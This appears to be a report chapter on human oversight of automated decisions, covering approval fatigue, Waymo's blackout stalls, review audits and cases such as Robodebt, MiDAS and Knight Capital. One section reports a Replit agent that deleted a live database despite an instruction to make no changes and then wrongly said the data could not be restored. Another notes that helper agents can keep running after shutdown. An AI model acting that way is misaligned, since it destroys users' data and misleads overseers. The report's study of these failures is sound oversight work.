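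In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace most of these prompts by default with auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. It had compared the two methods on sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how common such harm is overall.

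The search company Perplexity shares Anthropic's concern about habitual approval. It described approval fatigue as a core weakness when a US standards body asked for comments on agent security, according to a companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

### The San Francisco power cut

Makers of driverless cars have published much less about how often people intervene. In March 2026, US Senator Markey's office (2026) released a report on the remote staff who help these cars in uncertain or dangerous situations. Seven companies answered the senator's questions, but none disclosed how often these staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

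On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may occasionally also send remote staff a request to confirm that it should proceed. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

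That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and so many requests for confirmation came at once that remote staff fell behind. Some cars waited in the road for an answer, which made the traffic jams worse. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that its cars handled the early part of the blackout without many problems. By evening, the cars were encountering more dark junctions and sending more requests, which increasingly overloaded the system.

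In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo gave the number of its vehicles that operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm as 829. City officials used the company's data to count nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, as Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported. That is about two per car, although some stoppages probably had other causes, such as ordinary gridlock. (A summary of the hearing by the county's transportation authority, the SFCTA, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which probably means stoppages too.)

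People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of the emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo's telephone line for first responders became a second bottleneck. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

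Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. If he is right, the power cut suggests that requiring human confirmation can cause problems as well as prevent them. The cars had a workable rule for dark signals, but the wait for human confirmation helped block the streets.

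### Why help runs out all at once

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). A ratio like this can work well as long as cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons.

In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car drives for four hours on average between requests for help, and each request takes one minute of a person's time. The fleet sends 200 requests an hour, enough to keep three or four people busy. If the requests are independent, more than ten will be open at once less than 0.1% of the time, so a team of ten seems more than enough.

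Now a power cut makes each car need help after 15 minutes of driving instead of four hours. The ten staff can still give only 600 answers an hour. Each answer keeps one car moving for 15 minutes, so they can keep 150 cars moving at a time. Within about an hour, the other 650 are standing still, and each waits 65 minutes for an answer. To keep most of the fleet moving, the company would need at least 50 people, five times as many as on an ordinary day.

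The queue can also grow because a stopped car blocks those behind it, which may then need help as well. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law and technology, points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard to do if remote assistants handle each car as a separate case.

An organisation that staffs for average demand is relying on cases going wrong separately, but bad weather, a supplier's update or a power cut can make many go wrong at once. Claims after a hard frost follow this pattern, as do the surges of borderline posts that Lykouris and Weng studied. The average number of referrals per day doesn't show this clustering, so an organisation should also look at its busiest hours and check what the cases in them had in common.

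### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. It gave the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Wang reported that Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, told the hearing that in a widespread outage the company can now send an instruction to the whole fleet, and cars at dark lights no longer need to contact remote staff. Waymo also said that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

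Sending one instruction to every car makes sense when hundreds of them request the same confirmation and the answer is nearly always yes. Extra staff hired to handle these requests would have been idle for most of the year. But the change removes a check when the streets are at their most unusual, and a mistaken instruction would reach every car at once, so it deserves more scrutiny than any single confirmation, for instance a review by a second person.

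A claims office could do much the same on a frosty morning. A senior handler who would otherwise open 12 burst-pipe claims an hour could rule that the office will pay any water claim below £500 that comes with a plumber's invoice. Her colleagues would then be free to handle the larger claims.

Waymo's records would help other organisations plan for such surges, but the company has released only part of them. In January it would not tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the March hearing it would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

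### Agents that outrun their reviewers

Reviewers can fall behind without any emergency if an organisation keeps adding agents, because agents act faster than people can check their actions and each new agent adds to the volume. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, calls this oversight saturation. The automation bias and approval fatigue that follow may go unnoticed, because a long time can pass before a serious error gets through.

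The problem was still uncommon in mid-2026, at least in its multi-agent form. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, except for coding agents, which already start helper agents to work on parts of a task in parallel.

One remedy is to limit the rate of work. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or brings in more reviewers. Slowing or pausing agents can take effect immediately, but finding a qualified claims handler may take weeks. Some platforms also cap the number of agents that can run at the same time. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic's service for managed agents does this.

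Organisations can also reserve people's attention for actions that are risky or hard to undo, and let automated rules handle the rest. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, agents taking 10,000 actions an hour would take 80 irreversible ones, leaving a single reviewer 45 seconds for each. Somebody should still check a random sample of the other 9,920, in case the rules wrongly classed some as low-risk.

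Delaying an action's effect gives people more time to catch an error. If the claims office had held every refusal letter for two hours, none of the 18 wrong refusals on the frosty Tuesday would have reached a claimant, because the handler stopped the AI an hour and a half after the fault appeared. Claimants would have waited two hours longer for a refusal, but would still have heard well within the office's limit of two working days.

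Operators need a way to reverse actions that have already taken effect. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them together. This works well for changes to files and records and less well for payments, but it doesn't work for an email that a customer has read.

Finally, an agent needs something safe to do when nobody answers. Under auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and if there is no user to ask, the process ends. This usually does no harm, even if the code is half-finished. Because a taxi that stops in a junction does cause harm, Waymo's later instruction to pull over and park was better than simply waiting. A claims office might keep the claim open and send the claimant a date for the decision.

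The pause must also reach every agent involved. Reid and colleagues warn that helper agents can keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. They recommend passing the shutdown signal on to the helpers and giving each one a time limit. They offer all these controls as options and don't measure how well any of them works.

### Telling real review from a formality

Overrides can be rare because the AI is good or because reviewers are inattentive, and Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* against confusing the two. In the following example, two offices each decide 10,000 claims a month. Handlers in each office make 80 corrective overrides and 20 false ones, so the override rates are the same.

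| | Accurate AI, attentive handlers | Poor AI, inattentive handlers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's wrong decisions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 940 |
| Likely catch from 20 planted errors | 16 | 1 or 2 |
| Likely errors in a recheck of 50 decisions that handlers let stand | None | 4 or 5 |

Claude Code users rejected 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, which shows that they are willing to say no. The contrast is not conclusive either, since users may reject a plan because they want something different, while most of the commands they approve are probably harmless. Planted errors provide a more direct test. When Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% of them refused it.

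A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share of errors that handlers catch. If they catch 12 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. However, in an office whose AI makes 100 errors a month, planting another 100 in one month would double the errors in the queue and might make handlers more alert than usual. Spreading the planted errors over several months would reduce this effect.

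The planted cases should also resemble real failures. Reid and colleagues suggest reusing past cases, including near misses. The organisation first gives people enough time and resources to work out the right answers, then measures how many of the errors reviewers catch under their normal workload. If they do much worse under that workload, the likely problem is time rather than competence.

A second review should sample the decisions that handlers let stand as well as those they overrode. Even a small sample can expose a serious problem, as the recheck of 50 decisions in the table does, but a larger one is needed to establish that errors are rare. If a recheck of 300 decisions finds no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

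Time spent per case is easy to record but harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues recommend looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for complex cases that take no longer than simple ones. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. A claims handler who has stopped opening the photographs for large claims may have stopped reviewing, or may have become faster with practice. The office should check whether she still catches planted errors before concluding either.

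For agents that work in long chains of steps, Reid and colleagues propose asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a completed piece of work, why it happened, and where someone could have intervened. Kasneci and Kasneci also propose measuring the share of seriously wrong outputs that people corrected before anyone acted on them. A review team that reliably finds errors, but only after people have acted on them, would score poorly on this measure.

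All these measures involve watching people at work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the data to judge staff rather than to improve oversight, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it (Goodhart's law). They suggest responding to missed planted errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. If the office required six minutes per file, handlers could leave files open on their screens. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, but a handler could catch more of them by overriding anything that looked doubtful, so the office would have to count false overrides as well.

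## Case reports: wrong automated decisions that nobody stopped in time

Most of what outsiders know about faults that went unchecked comes from court rulings, official inquiries and journalism. The best-documented systems are Michigan's fraud detector, Australia's Robodebt, Cigna's claims software and Knight Capital's trading system. All four followed fixed rules written by people and used no machine learning. They are still relevant to reliance on AI because a person needs the same things to review or stop a decision whether a rule or a model produced it. A faulty rule should be easier to deal with than a faulty model, since anyone with access can read it and it treats identical cases identically. Organisations that failed to stop their own rules therefore have little reason to expect to do better with a model that nobody can read.

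### Michigan's overnight fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how it worked. The software compared the wages employers reported with those claimants had declared, and sent the claimant a questionnaire if the two differed. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post, was deemed to have committed fraud. The same applied to anyone who ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

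Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not determine. The form did not warn claimants that failing to respond would count against them. The software usually made its findings at night, then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If a claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the software intercepted her tax refunds, and the agency could garnish her wages. One of the five claimants faced a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. She had stopped reading the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

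Staff could have made the fraud findings themselves, and sometimes did. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review. Even this plan would have made it easier to accept the software's answer than to reject it, because only an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also wanted the agency to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh.

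The agency's head of policy, a lawyer, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021). It is unclear from the record whether he gave this advice to the director in charge from April 2014, her predecessor or both. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

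The director had the authority to change or stop MiDAS, and received updates on it every week or two. Staff told her that it was finding fraud too often, and she switched off its automatic fraud findings around August 2015, which was 22 months after the launch. The following month, when a US Labor Department official wrote that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings, she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. An agency spokesman told WDET that there was "nothing wrong with the system" and that employers had supplied inaccurate information (*Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*).

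Stopping MiDAS did not help the people it had already accused. One of the five claimants had misreported her wages, which she said was a mistake, and had moved house before the agency posted its questionnaire. The agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016, continuing for almost a year after the shutdown. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, by Carr, describes other claimants who lost homes or cars, or went bankrupt.

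The state did not finish reviewing its old fraud findings until August 2017. By then it had dropped criminal charges against 186 people and was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. A new law forbade fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. About 3,000 people shared a further $20 million under a settlement that a court approved in January 2024, more than eight years after the shutdown. The group was small partly because a 2019 Michigan Supreme Court ruling had reduced the number who qualified, as the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) acknowledges.

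Claimants had a right of appeal throughout, with several levels from the agency up to the state courts. This helped two of the agency's supervisors in 2023, when a federal appeals court held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* that they were immune from the remaining claims. The four claimants still suing them had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money. The judges found that this procedure violated no clearly established law, but did not decide whether the notices were adequate. The lower court had found that many claimants learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline had passed.

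### From 93% wrong to 44%

Published figures for how often Michigan was wrong differ by a factor of two. All of them come from the agency's own reviews.

| Announced | How the agency had made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | By computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | With some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
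| August 2017 (final) | By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| August 2017 (final) | Both groups together | 62,784 | 70% |

The best-known reversal rate, 93%, appeared in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). It represents 20,965 reversals, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), out of 22,427 cases. If all of those cases are among the 40,195 in the final count, the agency must have reversed about three quarters of the other 17,768, which brought the overall rate down to 85%.

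The agency's interim announcement in May, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reports 6,872 reversals among about 28,000 cases with staff involvement. The final announcement in August, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), lists only 22,589 cases in this group but more cases overall. The agency had evidently changed how it sorted or counted cases, so the two sets of figures do not cover quite the same groups. The final total excludes 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through the appeals process.

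Claimants could still owe money after a reversal, because in most of the reversed cases the agency concluded that they had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Only 13% of the reversals announced in May led to a refund, often because the agency had never collected the penalty. MiDAS was wrong about fraud in 85% of its computer-only cases and wrong about the overpayment in a smaller share, which the agency did not publish.

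The final 85% and 44% are hard to compare as error rates without and with human review, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. The cases that reached an investigator may have had stronger evidence of fraud from the start. Staff who decided cases also followed the same decision rules as the software, and "staff involvement" could be minimal. In one example from the lawsuits, an employee had opened the case, but the decision a few seconds later was logged under "batch", the label for an automatic step. Both happened well outside office hours. The agency's witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the finding.

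The reasons for the May reversals are more useful than the gap between the groups. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a claimant's earnings evenly over a whole quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks when she had not. The Labor Department later disallowed this practice, and the agency reversed such findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures. Another 15% of reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and 7.5% were based on information that arrived after the original decision.

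Asking claimants more questions would have prevented some of these errors, but most came from a rule that both staff and software applied, such as the outdated policy wording in the worked calculation. An investigator who followed the agency's instruction to spread the wages over the quarter would have confirmed the computer's mistake, even in an honest review.

### Robodebt and the warnings that changed nothing

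Australia used almost the same method on a larger scale. Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. It took a person's income from tax records, often for a whole year, and divided it equally between the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and was on benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work. By law, her benefits depended on her actual income in each fortnight.

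Before the Robodebt scheme, the Department of Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years, but had treated a discrepancy only as a reason to look further. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide more specific pay records. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the report's overview.

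Robodebt removed those steps. The department now left recipients to disprove the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep them for six months. It left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would reply online. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 of these letters a week, which matched the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

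The 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen that it would decide most cases by averaging earnings. It launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged earnings against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online process.

Few faulty systems can have attracted so many warnings.

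| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubt that averaging is consistent with the law | The proposal that goes to Cabinet does not mention averaging |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Newspapers report wrong debts and a suicide; a national welfare body complains to the minister | The department pauses the scheme, then resumes it |
| From 2016 | An appeals tribunal rejects averaged debts in case after case | The department corrects those debts and continues averaging |
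| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advise in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged income alone cannot prove a debt | The minister ends the practice on 19 November |

The tribunal came closest to a working override because it was independent, could see the evidence and could set a debt aside. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* gives the Commission's count of 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt based on averaging. In another 114, according to the Commission, it accepted averaging without considering the relevant law. The department could have appealed against the rulings it disliked, which might have produced a binding answer. Instead, it complied with each one and treated it as applying only to that person. Because the tribunal did not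 publish decisions at this level, other people with averaged debts could not learn from them.

Staff who doubted the robodebt scheme lacked the power to stop it. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an assistant director told colleagues in 2014 that she was uneasy about a proposal nobody had tested with policy or legal experts. Others told the royal commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some left the public service.

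The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into Robodebt in early 2017 and reported that it complied with the law. Ministers and officials then cited his report whenever anyone questioned the scheme. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, later found that one senior official had intentionally misled him and that another had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Commission investigated.

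Five years passed between the first legal warning and the end of income averaging. The government then repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, whereas the budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

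By 2017 the people in charge of Robodebt had ample evidence of the fault, so better error detection would not have saved the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore aimed several of its 57 recommendations at how warnings are handled. It recommended a process for managers to respond to front-line staff, a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to the attention of departmental heads, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. An insurer could apply the second idea by sending every successful appeal to whoever has the authority to stop the AI, with a count of similar claims.

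### Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used software called PxDx to check the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which it would cover the test or treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the software passed the claim to a company doctor, who signed the denial.

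The doctors could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he could sign 50 at a time in ten seconds. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is 100 hours of work in total, compared with the 30,000 hours needed at the six minutes per claim that the claims office allows for a review.

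Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that involved no AI and was mostly used to pay routine claims faster. It also pointed out that patients had already received the treatment, so a denial could not deprive them of care, although it could leave them with the bill. None of this contradicts the timings. The reporters did not establish how many denials were wrong, and a matching rule could be right most of the time. But the doctors' signatures are not evidence of whether the denials were correct, because nobody can compare a claim with a medical record in 1.2 seconds.

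Patients sued Cigna in California a few months later, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. Similar lawsuits against other insurers concern predictive algorithms. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) in a case against Humana describes the plaintiffs' allegation that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions of a program called nH Predict. The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. Even if accurate, that rate covers only the patients who appealed, and those with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal. If the allegation about discipline is true, Humana's staff, unlike Cigna's doctors, would have had time to disagree but been afraid to.

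### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, did not stop its system quickly, although they were competent, on site and had strong reasons to do so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained this failure in an order of October 2013.

Knight used eight servers to send customers' share orders to the market. In the days before 1 August 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of them and missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once activated an old trading function, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened at 9.30 am, orders that reached that server activated the old function. It was supposed to stop buying or selling once an order was complete, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that kept count of the shares traded, so the server kept sending orders.

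From about 8 am, before trading began, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. These could have warned staff, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they came in.

Once the market opened, the staff could see that something was badly wrong but had no written procedure for responding. They tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. It survived only because outside investors put in new money within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

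Removing the software was a sensible guess, but it was wrong. A rule to disconnect from the market before looking for the cause would have spared Knight's staff from guessing. Knight also had limits on how much capital it could risk, but breaching them did not automatically halt its orders. For a system that acts thousands of times a minute, an automatic halt is worth more than a vigilant supervisor, because even a two-minute human reaction would have cost Knight about $20 million.

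### An agent deletes a live database

AI agents can do damage in a single step. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit and posting publicly about it. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it then deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

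Lemkin asked the agent whether he could restore the data, and it answered that he could not. He tried anyway and recovered it. If he had relied on that answer, an error that took minutes to repair would have become permanent. An organisation that asks an AI how serious its own mistake is, or whether anyone can undo it, is relying on the system that has just failed.

Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Both changes limit what the agent can do before a person sees it. Lemkin's own safeguard was a plain-language instruction, which did not stop the agent. He was one customer with an experimental project, so the case is weak evidence of how often agents cause such damage in companies with stricter controls.

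### Amsterdam ends a trial

In 2025, *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* jointly reported that Amsterdam's welfare department had caught a fault in a machine-learning model while the fault was still small. The city had built the model, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for closer review. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged some groups, including people without Dutch nationality, more often than others. The developers adjusted it until the difference had largely gone.

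In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems, and the city abandoned it.

Amsterdam had decided beforehand what it would measure, and it still had caseworkers who knew how to do the job. Stopping caused little disruption because nothing depended on the model yet. Robodebt's managers had a similar opportunity to stop in 2015, when their pilots showed that most people did not respond, but the government had already counted the savings in its budget.

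### What was missing in each case

Every one of these organisations had some of the conditions for a working override, and the missing ones differed.

| Case | What the organisation had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | A director who could stop the system, and did | Independent facts about claimants' weekly earnings, and prompt reversal of past findings |
| Robodebt | Repeated, accurate warnings | Anyone both able and willing to stop it |
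| Cigna | Qualified doctors with formal authority | Time, and any need to open the file |
| Knight Capital | Skilled staff on the spot | A warning that people would read, and a prepared way to stop |
| Replit's agent | A working way to restore the data | A chance to review the deletion before it took effect |

More reviewers would have helped in few of these cases. Cigna's doctors needed more time, which hiring more doctors would have given them, but Michigan's investigators needed a different rule for calculating earnings, and Knight's engineers needed a one-page procedure.

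These diagnoses were made in hindsight. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the 97 emails that mattered from all the others Knight's staff received, and can treat the 114 tribunal decisions that accepted averaging as mistakes. Each failure also had several causes, and a case report can't establish which single change would have prevented it. Michigan's consultants recommended review by examiners, but nobody knows how many false accusations that would have stopped, given that the agency later reversed 44% of the findings that had gone to an investigator.

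Cases also come to light for reasons that have little to do with how common they are. Australia held a Royal Commission because Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people. Reporters learned about Cigna's 1.2 seconds because somebody gave them internal records. If a claims handler stops a faulty AI after 90 minutes and her colleagues reverse 18 refusals, the insurer may only write an internal note that no outsider reads. Public records are therefore little use for estimating how common such rescues are compared with failures like Robodebt.

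## Case reports: when the AI became unavailable

Robodebt ran for years after the first warning because the people in charge would not accept that it was faulty. When an AI service goes down, nobody can dispute the failure, and the difficulty is getting the work done without the service. Two events in 2026 put many organisations in this position at once. In June, a government order cut users off from two models for 19 days, and one morning in September, three AI companies' services failed at the same time.

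### The morning of 3 September 2026

Claude (Anthropic), Grok (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) and ChatGPT (OpenAI) all failed within about 80 minutes of one another. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from the companies' statements to WIRED and from copies of their status notices in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

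| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6.25 am | Anthropic reports errors in several Claude models |
| 6.30 am | SpaceXAI reports an outage of Grok |
| 6.41 am | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 7.43 am | A routing error makes ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex unavailable to some users |
| 7.58 am | OpenAI posts its first notice |
| 8.17 am | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 8.25 am | Anthropic says only two models are still affected |
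| 9.16 am | Claude's errors end |
| 9.55 am | OpenAI closes its incident |
| 10.05 am | SpaceXAI closes its incident |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three were affected at the same time for 93 minutes. That figure covers the whole period from the start of OpenAI's routing error to Claude's recovery, including almost an hour after OpenAI's fix. The overlap during the routing error itself was 34 minutes. The real figure probably lies between the two, because OpenAI's status page recorded another period of errors later, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Many requests still succeeded throughout, since "elevated errors" means only that more requests failed than usual.

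### What caused it

SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic is one of those partners. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* notes that Anthropic agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, so the Memphis outage is a plausible cause of both failures. But Anthropic has said only that an infrastructure issue caused its outage, and it also uses several other companies' data centres.

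Nothing comparable connects OpenAI to Memphis. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, although many people suspected a shared cloud service. The network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally. Notebookcheck found no entry for that day in Microsoft's own incident history for the eastern United States, where some coverage had pointed to Microsoft's data centres.

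Another theory is that people who could not reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This could happen in principle. If three equally large services each ran at 70% of capacity and two failed, the third would need more than twice its capacity to serve everyone. Software that automatically repeats failed requests makes the surge worse. If a program tries three more times after each failure, a service that is completely down receives four times its normal traffic. OpenAI (2026) reported that repeated requests slowed its recovery in one region during an outage on 3 February, although a faulty configuration change had started the outage.

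The timing in September fits the theory, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the other two. But OpenAI's explanation does not mention extra traffic, and nobody has published figures that show it. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* leaves open whether the theory is right or the failures were unrelated.

The overlap could plausibly have been a coincidence. Notebookcheck put ChatGPT's downtime at roughly 8 hours in 90 days and Claude's at roughly 13. If the two failed independently, they would both be down for about three minutes a quarter on average. An overlap of 34 minutes would then occur about once in three years, and one of 93 minutes about once in eight. Neither is rare enough to prove a link. Whatever the cause, an organisation counting on three minutes a quarter would have been badly short of alternatives that morning, which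 matters more for planning than whether the outages were linked.

### What the users heard, and when

The coding tool Cursor offers models from several companies. At 7.17 am, about 50 minutes after Anthropic's first notice, Cursor told users that Anthropic's models were failing, according to the copy of its notice in Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026). GitHub, whose Copilot assistant also offers a choice of models, took about as long to report trouble with Grok (Pingoru's *Incident with Grok Copilot AI Model Provider*, 2026). About 50 claims would have reached the claims office in that time. An organisation that gets its AI through another company therefore needs its own alarm for failed requests.

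Duke IT's *AI* (2026), an American university's service notice, told staff and students about problems with ChatGPT at 8.11 am and with Claude at 8.29 am, two hours after Claude's problems began. It gave no estimated repair time or alternative way of working. In an undated notice about a simultaneous outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa said it had seen no direct effect on campus. It advised people to use alternative tools for critical tasks if necessary, which helps only if those tools don't depend on the same services.

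These notices record when services failed, but not how much work stopped or whether anyone missed a deadline. Most of the users were students, academics and programmers, who can often put a task aside for a morning. The notices are therefore a poor guide to what happens when an insurer or a hospital loses a system that makes decisions.

The September outage would have caused the claims office little trouble. Three and a half hours without AI would have left about 210 claims waiting, but every claimant could still have heard within two working days. The office might sensibly have done nothing except look for urgent cases. A bank that has to screen card payments within seconds could not wait even a few minutes, so it would need a fallback that starts automatically.

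### Two models withdrawn by government order

The other event lasted far longer. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, without notice, rather than sort users by nationality. Access returned on 1 July.

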